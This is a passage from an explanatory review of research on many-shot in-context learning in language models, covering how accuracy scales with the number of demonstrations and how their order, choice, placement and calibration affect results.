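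| 1 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| 50 | 66.9 | 71.4 | 65.9 |
| 200 | 72.9 | 77.3 | 68.9 |
| 1,000 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 59.9 |

At ten demonstrations the three scores are nearly equal, so a few-shot experiment can't show which curve a task will follow. At 1,000, the first two are again within half a point of each other, but another doubling would add three points to the first and about 0.3 to the second. The third curve peaks where the gain from one more demonstration equals the loss it causes, at n = 3/(0.02 · ln 2), or about 216. Demonstrations beyond that point are still informative, but each one lowers the score overall.

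### Solutions written by the model, or no solutions at all

Having experts write hundreds of worked solutions is expensive, so Agarwal and colleagues tried having the model write its own. The model attempted each practice problem several times, and they used the attempts that ended in the correct answer as demonstrations. They call this reinforced ICL.

On MATH, accuracy with human-written solutions peaked at about 125 demonstrations and then fell. With model-written solutions, it levelled off at about 25 demonstrations, roughly five points higher, and did not drop significantly even at 500. On the eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks, accuracy was 72.1% with a standard prompt containing three human-written solutions and 83% with model-written solutions. Checking only the final answer fails to exclude some solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning, but these evidently did little harm. Agarwal and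 colleagues had picked those eight tasks partly because they were unlikely to be answered correctly by chance.

Another prompt left out the solutions. It listed many unsolved problems, followed by a short standard prompt that specified the answer format. On MATH, it did as well as or better than a prompt with the same problems and human-written solutions. The short standard prompt still contained four solved problems, but adding hundreds more solutions brought no benefit. This supports the idea that demonstrations can help a model recognise a kind of problem it can already solve. On BIG-Bench Hard, the prompt with unsolved problems scored 77.1%, between the scores of the other two prompts.

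In Kurdish translation, adding English sentences without their translations didn't help, because the new information was in the Kurdish. Comparing a prompt with and without its answers is therefore an easy way to test whether a model is learning anything from the answers.

### Labels that contradict training, and rules about numbers

Another way to separate learning from recognition is to make the demonstrations contradict what the model learned in training. Agarwal and colleagues took sentences from financial news, labelled negative, neutral or positive, and rotated the labels so that negative sentences were labelled "neutral", neutral ones "positive" and positive ones "negative". Accuracy was far below its level with the normal labels when there were few demonstrations, but came close to that level when there were many. The model's confidence in its answers first fell and then rose sharply,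 as one would expect if evidence for the new labels gradually outweighed the associations learned in training.

The model learned slowly, though. Even when the labels were the letters A, B and C, which have no meaning to overcome, accuracy rose by 18.2 points between 32 and 2,048 demonstrations. There are only six ways to match three letters to three sentiments, so a learner that could already judge sentiment would need just a few examples to find the right one. Some of the later demonstrations may have taught the model where the annotators drew the line between neutral and positive, but it probably also needed far more examples than it should have to learn which letter stood for which sentiment.

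Two tasks used numbers instead of text. In the first, a hidden linear rule sorted lists of 16, 32 or 64 random numbers into two classes. Gemini's accuracy rose with more demonstrations and roughly matched the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new list the most common class among the five most similar earlier lists. Gemini could have been doing something similar without finding the rule. For lists of 32 and 64 numbers, accuracy fell slightly beyond 512 demonstrations per class.

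The second task, running parity, is much harder to solve by similarity. The model reads 20 binary digits and must state, after each one, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 20 answers have to be right. The 8,192 demonstrations cover 0.8% of the roughly one million possible inputs. If the closest demonstration differs from the target item in one digit, its answers are wrong from that digit onwards. Yet this task had the largest gain in the study. Gemini also outscored a smaller network that Agarwal and colleagues trained on 20 times as many examples, though that network had no earlier training to draw on. The answers in the demonstrations were the words "Odd" and "Even", which hint at the rule, so the extra demonstrations may have helped the model more to apply a familiar rule reliably than to discover a new one.

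### Order and likelihood in the same study

Agarwal and colleagues also tested 50 fixed MATH demonstrations in ten random orders. Within each of the seven subject areas, accuracy varied considerably from order to order, and an order that did well on geometry could do badly on number theory. Overall accuracy varied less, as would happen if each order helped some questions and hurt others more or less at random, because such effects partly cancel in a larger set. Order still matters with 50 demonstrations, but this result isn't evidence that some orders are generally good for geometry.

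They then checked whether negative log-likelihood, which takes less compute to measure than accuracy, could predict accuracy. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a reference solution, where p is the probability the model gives to each token. It is lower when the model gives those tokens higher probabilities. Earlier studies had found that it falls predictably as prompts get longer.

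Negative log-likelihood was a poor guide to accuracy. On MATH and GPQA, accuracy with human-written solutions fell after 125 demonstrations, but the negative log-likelihood didn't rise. It was lower for prompts with human-written solutions than for prompts with model-written ones, although the model-written ones often led to higher accuracy. When MATH demonstrations preceded GSM8K questions, accuracy kept improving while the negative log-likelihood barely changed. A problem has many correct solutions, and the measurement covers only one of them, so a model can get better at predicting a textbook author's wording without getting better at solving the problem.

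Scoring the model's own solutions didn't fix this. A solution was usually most probable under a prompt about as long as the one that had produced it, and probability varied with prompt length in similar ways for correct and incorrect solutions.

### Sorting messages into many topics

Gemini was a large proprietary model that outsiders couldn't inspect. Bertsch and colleagues studied small open models with about 7 billion weights, mostly versions of Llama 2, on the bank messages and four similar classification tasks. For a Llama 2 version with an 80,000-token context window, increasing the demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points, and by 50.8 on the task that gained most.

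Accuracy generally kept improving with more demonstrations on tasks that had more labels. The 80,000-token model reached 95% of its best accuracy with 75 demonstrations for 6 labels, 500 for 50 or 68 labels, 750 for the 77 bank topics, and 1,000 for 151 labels. On the 151-label task, the much larger models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off after fewer demonstrations.

Long prompts also reduced the value of choosing demonstrations carefully. On the bank messages, retrieval by shared words beat random choice by 51.5 points with one demonstration, but by only 4.9 with 1,500. A random set of that size has about 19 messages per topic, so it will often contain a close match anyway. A fixed set is also cheaper to use, because a company can process it once and store the result, whereas retrieval requires fresh processing for every message.

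With small amounts of data, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. On most of the datasets, full fine-tuning on far more examples than fit in the context window gave the best results. On the dataset with 151 labels, however, neither form of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples. Bertsch and colleagues also gave fine-tuning an unfair advantage by keeping whichever version of the model scored best on the test questions, so prompting's lead with small amounts of data may be larger than reported. Once trained, a fine-tuned model needs less compute per answer because it doesn't have to process a thousand demonstrations each time.

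To find out why more demonstrations help, researchers limited which ones the model could use while reading the others. They divided 500 bank messages into blocks of 50 and let each block draw only on itself, the two blocks before it and the first block, which matters because transformers tend to direct a lot of attention to the start of a text. The target item could still draw on every block. Accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 80.0% when each block could draw on everything before it. It fell to 18.7% when each block could draw only on itself.

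Bertsch and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations help mainly because the model has more to look up when answering, and that it doesn't need to process them all together. Some shared processing is necessary, since accuracy was near zero with blocks of fewer than ten demonstrations. The limit on shared processing was also fairly loose. With blocks of 50, a demonstration could draw directly on up to 199 others, and indirectly on more through the network's layers.

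Looking up similar messages is a natural way to sort bank queries, but it can't explain the gains on parity. Agarwal and colleagues point out this conflict and note that Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models rely less on similar examples. Gemini's size might therefore explain the difference, but Agarwal and colleagues leave the question open.

### Which tasks gain on newer models

In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on a wider range of tasks with up to 32 demonstrations. DROP asks questions about a passage, FDA and SWDE involve extracting facts from documents and web pages, and ARC-Challenge asks multiple-choice science questions. DROP and the two translation tasks use their own metrics, and the rest use accuracy.

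| Task | Baseline | 4 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 10.8 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| FDA | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| SWDE | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| GPQA | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| English to German | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
| German to English | 44.8 | 46.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

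Four demonstrations raised the ARC-Challenge score by 55 points, and the next 28 added nothing. Four questions can't teach a model much science, so they probably showed it how to give its answers. Extraction also gained most from the first four, but continued to improve slightly, perhaps because further examples showed which details to extract. German is common in training data, and its translation scores rose by only two or three points, far less than Bemba's. GPQA scores fell by 3.1 points after the first four demonstrations, but a drop that small could easily be due to chance. Even with all 448 questions, two independent scores near 50% would have to differ by about 6.5 points to be statistically significant.

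Upasani and colleagues also gave the bank messages to Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 5,390 demonstrations. They describe a plateau at 50 to 70 demonstrations per topic. In their runs with random demonstrations, accuracy rose from 80.8% at 50 per topic to 82.3% at 70, where the context window was full. That is about three points per doubling of the number of demonstrations, which would not look flat on a logarithmic axis. But reordering the demonstrations alone changed accuracy by two to three points, so the curve could be either flat or rising between 50 and 70.

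A version of the same model without instruction training scored only 35.9% with 5,390 demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues' 80,000-token Llama 2, which also had no instruction training, reached 88% on these messages when it had to choose from the list of valid topics. Much of the newer model's difficulty may therefore have come from having to write a valid label.

The two studies got different results for retrieval in long prompts. When Upasani and colleagues picked the most similar messages within each topic, accuracy fell from 83.4% with one message per topic to 67.4% with 70. When Bertsch and colleagues used retrieval on the same dataset, accuracy with a full context window was within about two points of its best. The studies used different models, retrieval methods and rules for valid answers, so it isn't clear which difference caused the decline.

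### Images and video

Jiang and colleagues extended many-shot prompting to images in 2024. According to *Why Thousands of Examples Beat Dozens Every Time*, a web version of their study, Gemini 1.5 Pro generally improved log-linearly with the number of demonstrations, while GPT-4o improved less steadily.

More recent image models still gain from additional examples. *Watch and Learn* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on five image tasks. Going from four demonstrations to 16 removed 53.9% of its errors and raised its accuracy from 66.6% to about 85%. Two versions with extra training in learning from image examples started at around 90%, and the additional demonstrations removed 67.5% and 69.0% of their errors. Which model appears to learn better from its prompt depends on the measure. The trained versions had a larger share of their errors removed, but they gained only seven or eight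 percentage points, compared with 18 for the original, because they had less room to improve.

The effect of adding examples differs across video tasks. *VideoNet* (2026) gave models up to three example clips, then asked whether a new clip showed a particular specialised action. The gains were small and inconsistent across models, and people learned much more from the same examples. In the easier version of the test, GPT-5.4 reached 81.0% with three examples, while people reached 93.5%.

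Google DeepMind's *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) reports that two video-generation models, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, made fewer errors across many vision and reasoning tasks as the number of examples grew. On one controlled task, combining examples with generating several videos and keeping the best improved results by more than the sum of the two methods' separate gains. The examples may have improved the set of videos to choose from by showing the models what to do.

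### Why scores sometimes fall

Some declines are too large to be noise. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion weights scored 67.9% with a fixed 256 demonstrations, but 86.4% when a program chose the number for each question, using about 60. The program tries increasing numbers of demonstrations and stops once the model's uncertainty about its answer is low enough. This comparison changes the method as well as the number, so it doesn't show that 60 demonstrations for every question would have done equally well.

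*AdapShot* also reports results for a much smaller model, openPangu-Embedded-1B, with fixed numbers of demonstrations. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option science questions, its accuracy was 68.7% with no demonstrations, 67.9% with eight and 18.2% with 128. Random guessing would score about 25%, and a model that merely failed to learn from the demonstrations should do at least that well, so with 128 demonstrations the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

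Upasani and colleagues suggest that declines come from dispersed attention. When a transformer processes a token, it gives each earlier position i a relevance score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights:

weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Attention weights always add up to 1, so every added demonstration takes some weight from the others. Suppose each demonstration is a single position, and one useful demonstration scores 5 points higher than the rest. Since exp(5) is about 148, it gets 94% of the weight among 10 others, 60% among 100 and 13% among 1,000. To keep its share constant, its lead would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of other demonstrations.

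Dispersed attention is a plausible mechanism, but Upasani and colleagues didn't measure attention, and several of the results above are hard to explain by it alone. Gemini kept improving on parity up to 8,192 demonstrations, which took up 540,000 tokens. On MATH, more than 125 human-written solutions hurt accuracy, whereas 500 model-written ones caused no significant drop. Unless the model-written solutions were much shorter, attention should have been about as dispersed in both cases. Dispersed attention is also less harmful when the other demonstrations are informative, because the model is still attending to evidence about the task.

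If long prompts made the model lose track of the task, it should have assigned lower likelihoods to the reference solutions. On MATH and GPQA it didn't, even where accuracy fell, which is further evidence against this explanation. The model may have increasingly imitated the style of the human-written solutions, which may work less well for it than its own style. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this, and they say they don't fully understand the decline.

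On XSum, a summarisation task, scores fell beyond 50 demonstrations, and Agarwal and colleagues found a clue to why. The model had begun to put invented publication times before its summaries, such as "12 September 2016 Last updated at 14:32 GMT", though none of the summaries in the prompt contained such dates. Most of the invented years were between 2014 and 2017, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the model was reproducing headers from archived news pages in its training data. If so, the longer prompt had led the model to imitate the wrong kind of document. The demonstrations were all correct and relevant, so their quality can't have caused the fall in scores.

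Upasani and colleagues' other GPQA experiment, which used worked solutions as demonstrations, is harder to interpret. Accuracy peaked at four demonstrations and then declined, but the solutions came from 133 of the 198 test questions. The researchers describe removing the question being tested from the demonstrations only in their retrieval experiments. If they didn't do so here, a prompt with 32 solutions would have included the solution to that question about 16% of the time. This should have raised accuracy as demonstrations were added, so the decline might have been steeper without it.

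### What a curve over n cannot separate

Scores may rise with more examples because the model benefits from new information or just because the prompt is longer. Agarwal and colleagues checked this for Bemba by repeating 25 sentence pairs until the prompt held as many as 1,000. The score hardly changed, so the gain from 997 different pairs came from their content. Most of the other tasks have no such check.

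Longer prompts can also change how often each label appears. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) therefore balances the labels where possible in prompts of 1 to 32 demonstrations. At each count, it uses the same ten sets of demonstrations for every question, so the spread in results across sets gives an idea of how much the choice of demonstrations matters.

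That spread can be misleading at the right-hand end of a curve. Agarwal and colleagues had only 997 sentence pairs for each language, so every random draw of 997 shots contained the same pairs, and only their order could differ. The scores there will agree closely even if a different set of 997 pairs would have given a noticeably different result.

Reporting the best point on a curve also exaggerates the gain, unless the experimenters choose that point using separate questions. Agarwal and colleagues' headline figures seem to use the number of examples that scored best on the test itself. Suppose six prompt lengths work equally well and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will then beat the shortest prompt's score by about 2.5 points on average. That could be half of a 5-point gain, but it wouldn't account for a 36-point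 gain on parity.

A smooth average can hide abrupt changes on individual questions. Each bank message might become easy once the prompt contains a similar enough example. If that happens at different values of n for different messages, average accuracy will rise gradually. A model that slowly improves its understanding of all 77 topics could produce the same curve. Telling these two cases apart requires the answers to each question at every value of n, which these studies rarely report.

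## Shuffling the same demonstrations

Shuffling a prompt's demonstrations changes their order but not their number, content or labels, so any reliable change in accuracy must come from the order. An ideal learner would ignore the order of independent demonstrations, so a large change also shows that the model isn't using them as well as it could.

### Four film reviews in 24 orders

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four demonstrations in all 24 possible orders. The demonstrations came from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, on which guessing is right about half the time. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. With a good order, the largest GPT-2 passed 90%, close to models fine-tuned on more than 60,000 sentences. Larger models' accuracy varied less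 between orders on SST-2, but models with billions of weights still varied widely on Subj, where the task is to classify sentences as subjective or objective.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found the same problem in a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights. Reordering four demonstrations could move its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. With only two demonstrations, the model scored 88.5% when a negative review came before a positive one, and 51.3% when the same reviews were swapped.

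Chance can't explain differences this large. Lu and colleagues tested each order on 256 sentences. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the best and worst of the 24 orders would typically score about 12 points apart.

### Recency and majority-label bias

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the variation to two biases. The model tended to give the answer that appeared most often in the prompt (majority-label bias) and to repeat answers from near the end of it (recency bias). After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the model strongly favoured "negative". When three positive reviews were followed by one negative, recency bias outweighed majority-label bias, and nearly 90% of the model's answers were negative.

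The same biases appeared when the model completed factual statements, such as where a person was born. With four demonstrations, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, though only 24.7% should have. The excess was nearly twice as large for the last two demonstrations as for the first two.

These biases mostly shift the model's probabilities towards one label, so a bad order can lower accuracy even though the model can still tell the inputs apart. With one SST-2 prompt, the model gave too many reviews a high probability of being positive. Counting a review as positive only when that probability exceeded 68%, instead of the usual 50%, would have given 94% accuracy.

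### Calibration against an empty input

If the bias is a simple shift, measuring it should make it possible to remove it. Zhao and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They keep the demonstrations in place and replace the target item with something that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. They record the probability of each label. An unbiased model would give 50% to each of two labels, but in their example "positive" got 61.8% and "negative" 38.2%.
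3. For each real target item, they divide each label's probability by the one recorded for "N/A" and choose the label with the larger result.

If the model gives a review 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative", dividing each by the label's probability on an empty input gives 58/61.8 = 0.94 and 42/38.2 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "negative". In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs.

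With four SST-2 demonstrations, calibration raised the smaller GPT-3's average accuracy from 59.1% to 79.9%. The standard deviation across five sets of demonstrations fell from 10.2 points to 7.8. The largest GPT-3's average accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%, but its standard deviation fell from 3.3 points to 1.0. Each set came in one arbitrary order, so these figures combine the effects of the order and choice of demonstrations.

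Lu and colleagues tried calibration on different orders of two demonstrations. Accuracy rose considerably but still varied a lot from order to order, so a uniform shift towards one label is only part of the problem.

### Choosing an order by its entropy

Lu and colleagues noticed that most bad orders made the model give one label far too often. They used this to pick good orders without any extra labelled examples:

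1. For each of the 24 orders, the model continues the prompt and so invents a new review with a label.
2. The researchers discard the invented labels, which may be wrong, and pool the reviews.
3. Under each order, the model labels all the pooled reviews.
4. The researchers score each order by how evenly the model uses the labels, and keep the four orders with the highest scores.

Their main score, GlobalE, is the entropy of the labels:

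GlobalE = −Σ p_v ln p_v

where p_v is the share of reviews that get label v. If an order produces 12 positive and 12 negative labels, its score is 0.69, the maximum for two labels. If it produces 22 and 2, its score is 0.29. A second score, LocalE, calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for each review and then averages it, which penalises orders that make the model overconfident about everything.

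GlobalE improved accuracy by an average of 13% across eleven classification tasks relative to using all orders, and LocalE improved it by 9.6%. The table shows some of the GlobalE results. The last column averages the four orders that scored best on the evaluation questions themselves, so its figures are partly due to luck.

| Model | Task | All orders | Chosen by GlobalE | Best four in hindsight |
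|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.8 billion weights | SST-2 | 74.5% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | SST-2 | 66.8% | 81.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | SST-2 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | Subj | 71.2% | 76.3% | 81.1% |

GlobalE assumes that a good order will lead the model to predict each label about equally often. That suits SST-2, but if 95% of a company's messages were about the same topic, GlobalE could favour orders that make the model spread its answers too evenly. Calibration similarly assumes that the model should give each label equal probability when the input is "N/A".

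The entropy scores also need a fixed list of labels, so they are undefined for open-ended answers, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out. Longer prompts have too many orders to search. Another method, Batch-ICL, removes the effect of order by giving the model each demonstration in a separate prompt and combining the results, but its developers have tested it only on classification.

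### Order compared with the choice of demonstrations

These early studies left open whether the order of demonstrations matters as much as the choice of demonstrations. *Order Matters* compared the two effects on models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and on GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model. For each task, the researchers drew ten sets of demonstrations, put each set in ten orders, and tested all 100 prompts on the same 500 questions. Classification prompts had two demonstrations per label, between 8 and 28 in total, and prompts for free-form tasks had 8.

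Let aᵢⱼ be the accuracy with set i in order j, for M sets and P orders. The two measures are

order sensitivity = (1/M) Σᵢ std(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢ_P)

selection sensitivity = (1/P) Σⱼ std(a₁ⱼ, …, a_Mⱼ)

and their ratio is r = selection sensitivity / order sensitivity. If r is above 1, the choice of demonstrations matters more, and if it is below 1, order matters more. Here is an invented grid with three sets and three orders:

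| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 70% | 74% | 78% | 4.0 |
| Set B | 76% | 78% | 80% | 2.0 |
| Set C | 79% | 82% | 85% | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | |

Order sensitivity, the average of the right-hand column, is 3.0 points. Selection sensitivity, the average of the bottom row, is 4.1 points. In this grid, the choice of demonstrations therefore matters about 1.35 times as much as their order.

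The next table gives the real results, averaged over tasks, with both sensitivities in percentage points.

| Model | Weights | Order | Selection | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 1.34 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 1.29 | 1.66 | 1.29 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B | 2.04 | 2.09 | 1.02 |
| Gemma-2 | 9B | 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.27 |
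| Gemma | 2B | 2.17 | 2.79 | 1.29 |
| Gemma | 7B | 1.61 | 1.70 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | 1B | 1.84 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 | 3B | 1.52 | 1.72 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill | 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek Distill | 7B | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3 | 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | not disclosed | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

On average, selection sensitivity was only 14% higher than order sensitivity. The ratio of selection to order sensitivity (r) averaged 1.46 on tasks with free-form answers and 1.09 on classification. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest ratio, mainly because of two classification tasks. On DBPedia, which has 14 categories, its order sensitivity was 6.1 points and its selection sensitivity was 4.8. On GSM8K, both were below one point.

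### Real order effects and random variation

A ratio near 1 might not mean that order and choice matter equally, because random noise adds to both measures. Suppose the true standard deviation of accuracy is 1 point from reordering the demonstrations and 3 points from changing them, so r should be 3. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points would raise these figures to √(1 + 9) = 3.2 and √(9 + 9) = 4.2, and the measured ratio would be only 1.3. *Order Matters* doesn't report how much accuracy changes when the same prompt runs twice, so the true ratios may be further from 1 than the table suggests.

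Some of this noise remains even if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A shuffle may turn some answers right and others wrong without making the order any better for new questions. If 30% of 500 questions behave like coin tosses under reordering, accuracy will vary from order to order with a standard deviation of

√(0.3 × 0.25 / 500) = 1.2 points

which is about the order sensitivity of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5. If every question behaved this way, the figure would be 2.2 points. Llama 3 8B had an order sensitivity of 8.8 points on DBPedia, so some orders must have been genuinely better for that model and task.

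A more direct test is to choose an order on one set of questions and try it on another. *Order Matters* tried 128 orders on up to 1,000 practice questions, then tested the best one on the 500 test questions. On DBPedia, this raised Llama 3.1 8B from an average of 32.6% to 63.7%. On GSM8K, the order chosen on the practice questions beat the average order by 1.7 points, averaged across eleven models. The order that scored highest on the test questions beat it by 3.7 points. About half of the best order's apparent advantage on GSM8K was therefore luck, or at least something that could not be found using practice questions.

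When a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, some of the variation in accuracy between orders is random. To remove it, an experimenter can run one order repeatedly and subtract the variance between those runs from the variance between orders. This follows from the kind of variance breakdown that Wang applies to language-model tests. For example, if accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders and 1.6 points across repeated runs of one order, the effect of order has a standard deviation of √(2.0² − 1.6²) = 1.2 points.

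Some order effects are real but make little practical difference. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with eight demonstrations in 16 random orders. The probability the model assigned to the correct answer had an average standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points across orders. Averaging the model's probabilities over all 16 orders raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could be chance. Of the 359 questions that this average got wrong, 319 were wrong under every order, so choosing the best of the 16 orders for each question could have corrected only 40.

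*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports that the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, varied little with order, with a standard deviation of about 11% of its average. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) found that the effect of order depended on the task. Reordering changed at most 0.5% of two Gemini models' results on GSM8K, but 32% to 54% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The paper suggests that order can influence which of several equivalent programs a model writes, so many of these changes may be harmless.

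Newer models can still be very sensitive to order in related tasks. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested models on combining many items into one answer. For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst arrangements. The models generally did best when the items that formed the majority came first, the opposite of what recency bias would suggest. These items were inputs to process, not demonstrations, so the result doesn't show how much order matters in ordinary few-shot prompts.

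### Whether a good order transfers

An order that works for one model can fail for another. Lu and colleagues found an order that gave the largest GPT-2 88.7% accuracy and the next largest 51.6%. When they ranked all 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion weights had a correlation of only 0.05. That correlation alone is weak evidence, because the larger model scored about 94% on SST-2 under almost any order, so its ranking mostly reflects noise. But the pattern of labels didn't transfer reliably either. For example, putting both negative reviews first could help one model and hurt another.

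*Order Matters* tested whether the best order for one dataset also helps on another. On GSM8K, the nine models averaged 43.9% with the best order for that dataset and 40.0% with a random order. The best order from MATH also gave 40.0%. On MATH, the best order from GSM8K gave 14.5%, while random orders averaged 14.8%.

This is a demanding test because the demonstrations were different. An "order" here means a rearrangement of an alphabetical list, such as putting the fifth problem first, and the fifth GSM8K problem may have nothing in common with the fifth MATH problem. The result rules out a useful ordering based on alphabetical position, but one based on content, such as putting easy problems before hard ones, might still transfer.

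### Orders of long prompts

Lu and colleagues found that adding demonstrations to GPT-2 prompts did not reliably reduce order sensitivity and sometimes increased it. Zhao and colleagues still saw large variation across prompts with 16 demonstrations. But Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10 on all five of their classification tasks.

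Part of that drop comes from higher accuracy. If a model gets 90% of the questions right under each of two orders, it must get at least 80% of the same questions right both times, so at most 20% of its answers can change. At 30% accuracy, all of them could change. Fewer changed answers still make a long prompt more predictable, but they don't prove that the model has become better at ignoring order.

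Random shuffles also almost never produce certain extreme orders, such as one that groups all the demonstrations with the same label. Bertsch and colleagues tested this order on the dataset with 151 topics, using a version of Llama 2 with a 32,000-token window. With few demonstrations, grouping made very little difference, since most topics had at most one. With 1,169 demonstrations, or about eight per topic, it lowered accuracy by 25.7 points.

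Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the model benefits when each demonstration is near others with different labels. This fits their finding that demonstrations need some nearby context but little from far away. Recency bias may also contribute, because a grouped list ends with several demonstrations on the same topic. Either way, someone who exports examples from a database sorted by topic should shuffle them before putting them in a prompt.

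The finding that order matters less in long prompts comes from classification tasks. Chung and colleagues found that results on mathematics problems with worked solutions varied more across orders as they added demonstrations.

### Moving the whole block

The input to a chat model often starts with a system prompt, which contains general instructions, followed by the user's message. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) placed the same block of five demonstrations, in the same order, at four different positions in the prompt. They tested ten open models on eight tasks. The table shows average accuracy on MMLU.

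| Position of the demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 33.6% |
| Start of the system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of the system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of the user's message | 68.7% |
| End of the user's message, after the question | 45.2% |

Cobbina and Zhou report that placing the demonstrations early in the prompt worked best on average. On MMLU, however, the only significant difference was that placing them after the question did worse than each of the other placements, so the evidence there supports only putting them before the question. The paper gives the largest swing in accuracy as 20 points in one passage and 50 in another, so neither figure is reliable.

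The best position varied by model and task, so Cobbina and Zhou recommend testing the placement instead of relying on a default. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, usually did best with the demonstrations in the system prompt. Llama 3 70B more often did best with them at the start of the user's message, and on GSM8K it did better with them after the question.

Some of the MMLU difference may come from answer format. The average without demonstrations was 33.6%, which is low for a group that includes models with 70 billion weights, given that guessing gets 25%. Many answers may have been marked wrong because the scoring program couldn't read them. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found that much of the reported sensitivity to a prompt's wording came from scoring methods that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. They didn't test the position of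 demonstrations, but badly placed demonstrations could cause the same kind of failure.

### Why reading from left to right makes order matter

In most current language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because a causal mask sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives it no weight. If demonstration A comes before B, the model's internal representation of B can depend on A, but its representation of A cannot depend on B. Swapping them reverses this. The target item can attend to both demonstrations, but their order has already affected their representations.

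*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports that small transformers with a causal mask did no better than guessing on a task that required undoing a shuffle, while those without the mask were almost perfect.

Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, compared ordinary models with prefix models, in which each part of the prompt can use information from every other part. They gave each model ten demonstrations in 20 orders. Among the questions that a majority vote across orders got right, they measured the share that the model got wrong under at least one order. On SST-5, a version of the film-review task with five labels, the share was 58.4% for Llama 2 13B and 6.7% for Flan-T5-XXL, a prefix model. On MMLU, the shares were 19.5% and 11.1%.

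Flan-T5-XXL was stable on SST-5, but its majority-vote accuracy was only 36.4%, compared with 48.3% for Llama 2. Flan-UL2, another prefix model, reached 55.0% with a share of 10.1%, so stability doesn't require low accuracy. The two groups also differed in their training, so the mask may not explain the whole gap. Xiang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the models by moving one demonstration through the list and comparing its internal representations at different positions. The similarity was typically above 0.90 in a smaller Flan-T5, but fell as low as 0.55 in a smaller Llama 2.

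Models also receive information about each token's position, which gives order a second way to affect the answer. Chlon and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B by restarting the position numbers at each demonstration, so that they no longer encoded the order of the demonstrations. On a prediction task where order carried no information, the variance across orders fell by a factor of about 21, while loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. The causal mask was still in place, so the position numbers must have caused most of the order sensitivity in that task.

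They also trained small transformers from scratch, and those without position information had essentially no order sensitivity. But these networks were built to ignore the order of their inputs unless something marks the positions. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that left-to-right attention makes order matter even without position numbers, so removing the numbers from an ordinary language model wouldn't fully solve the problem.

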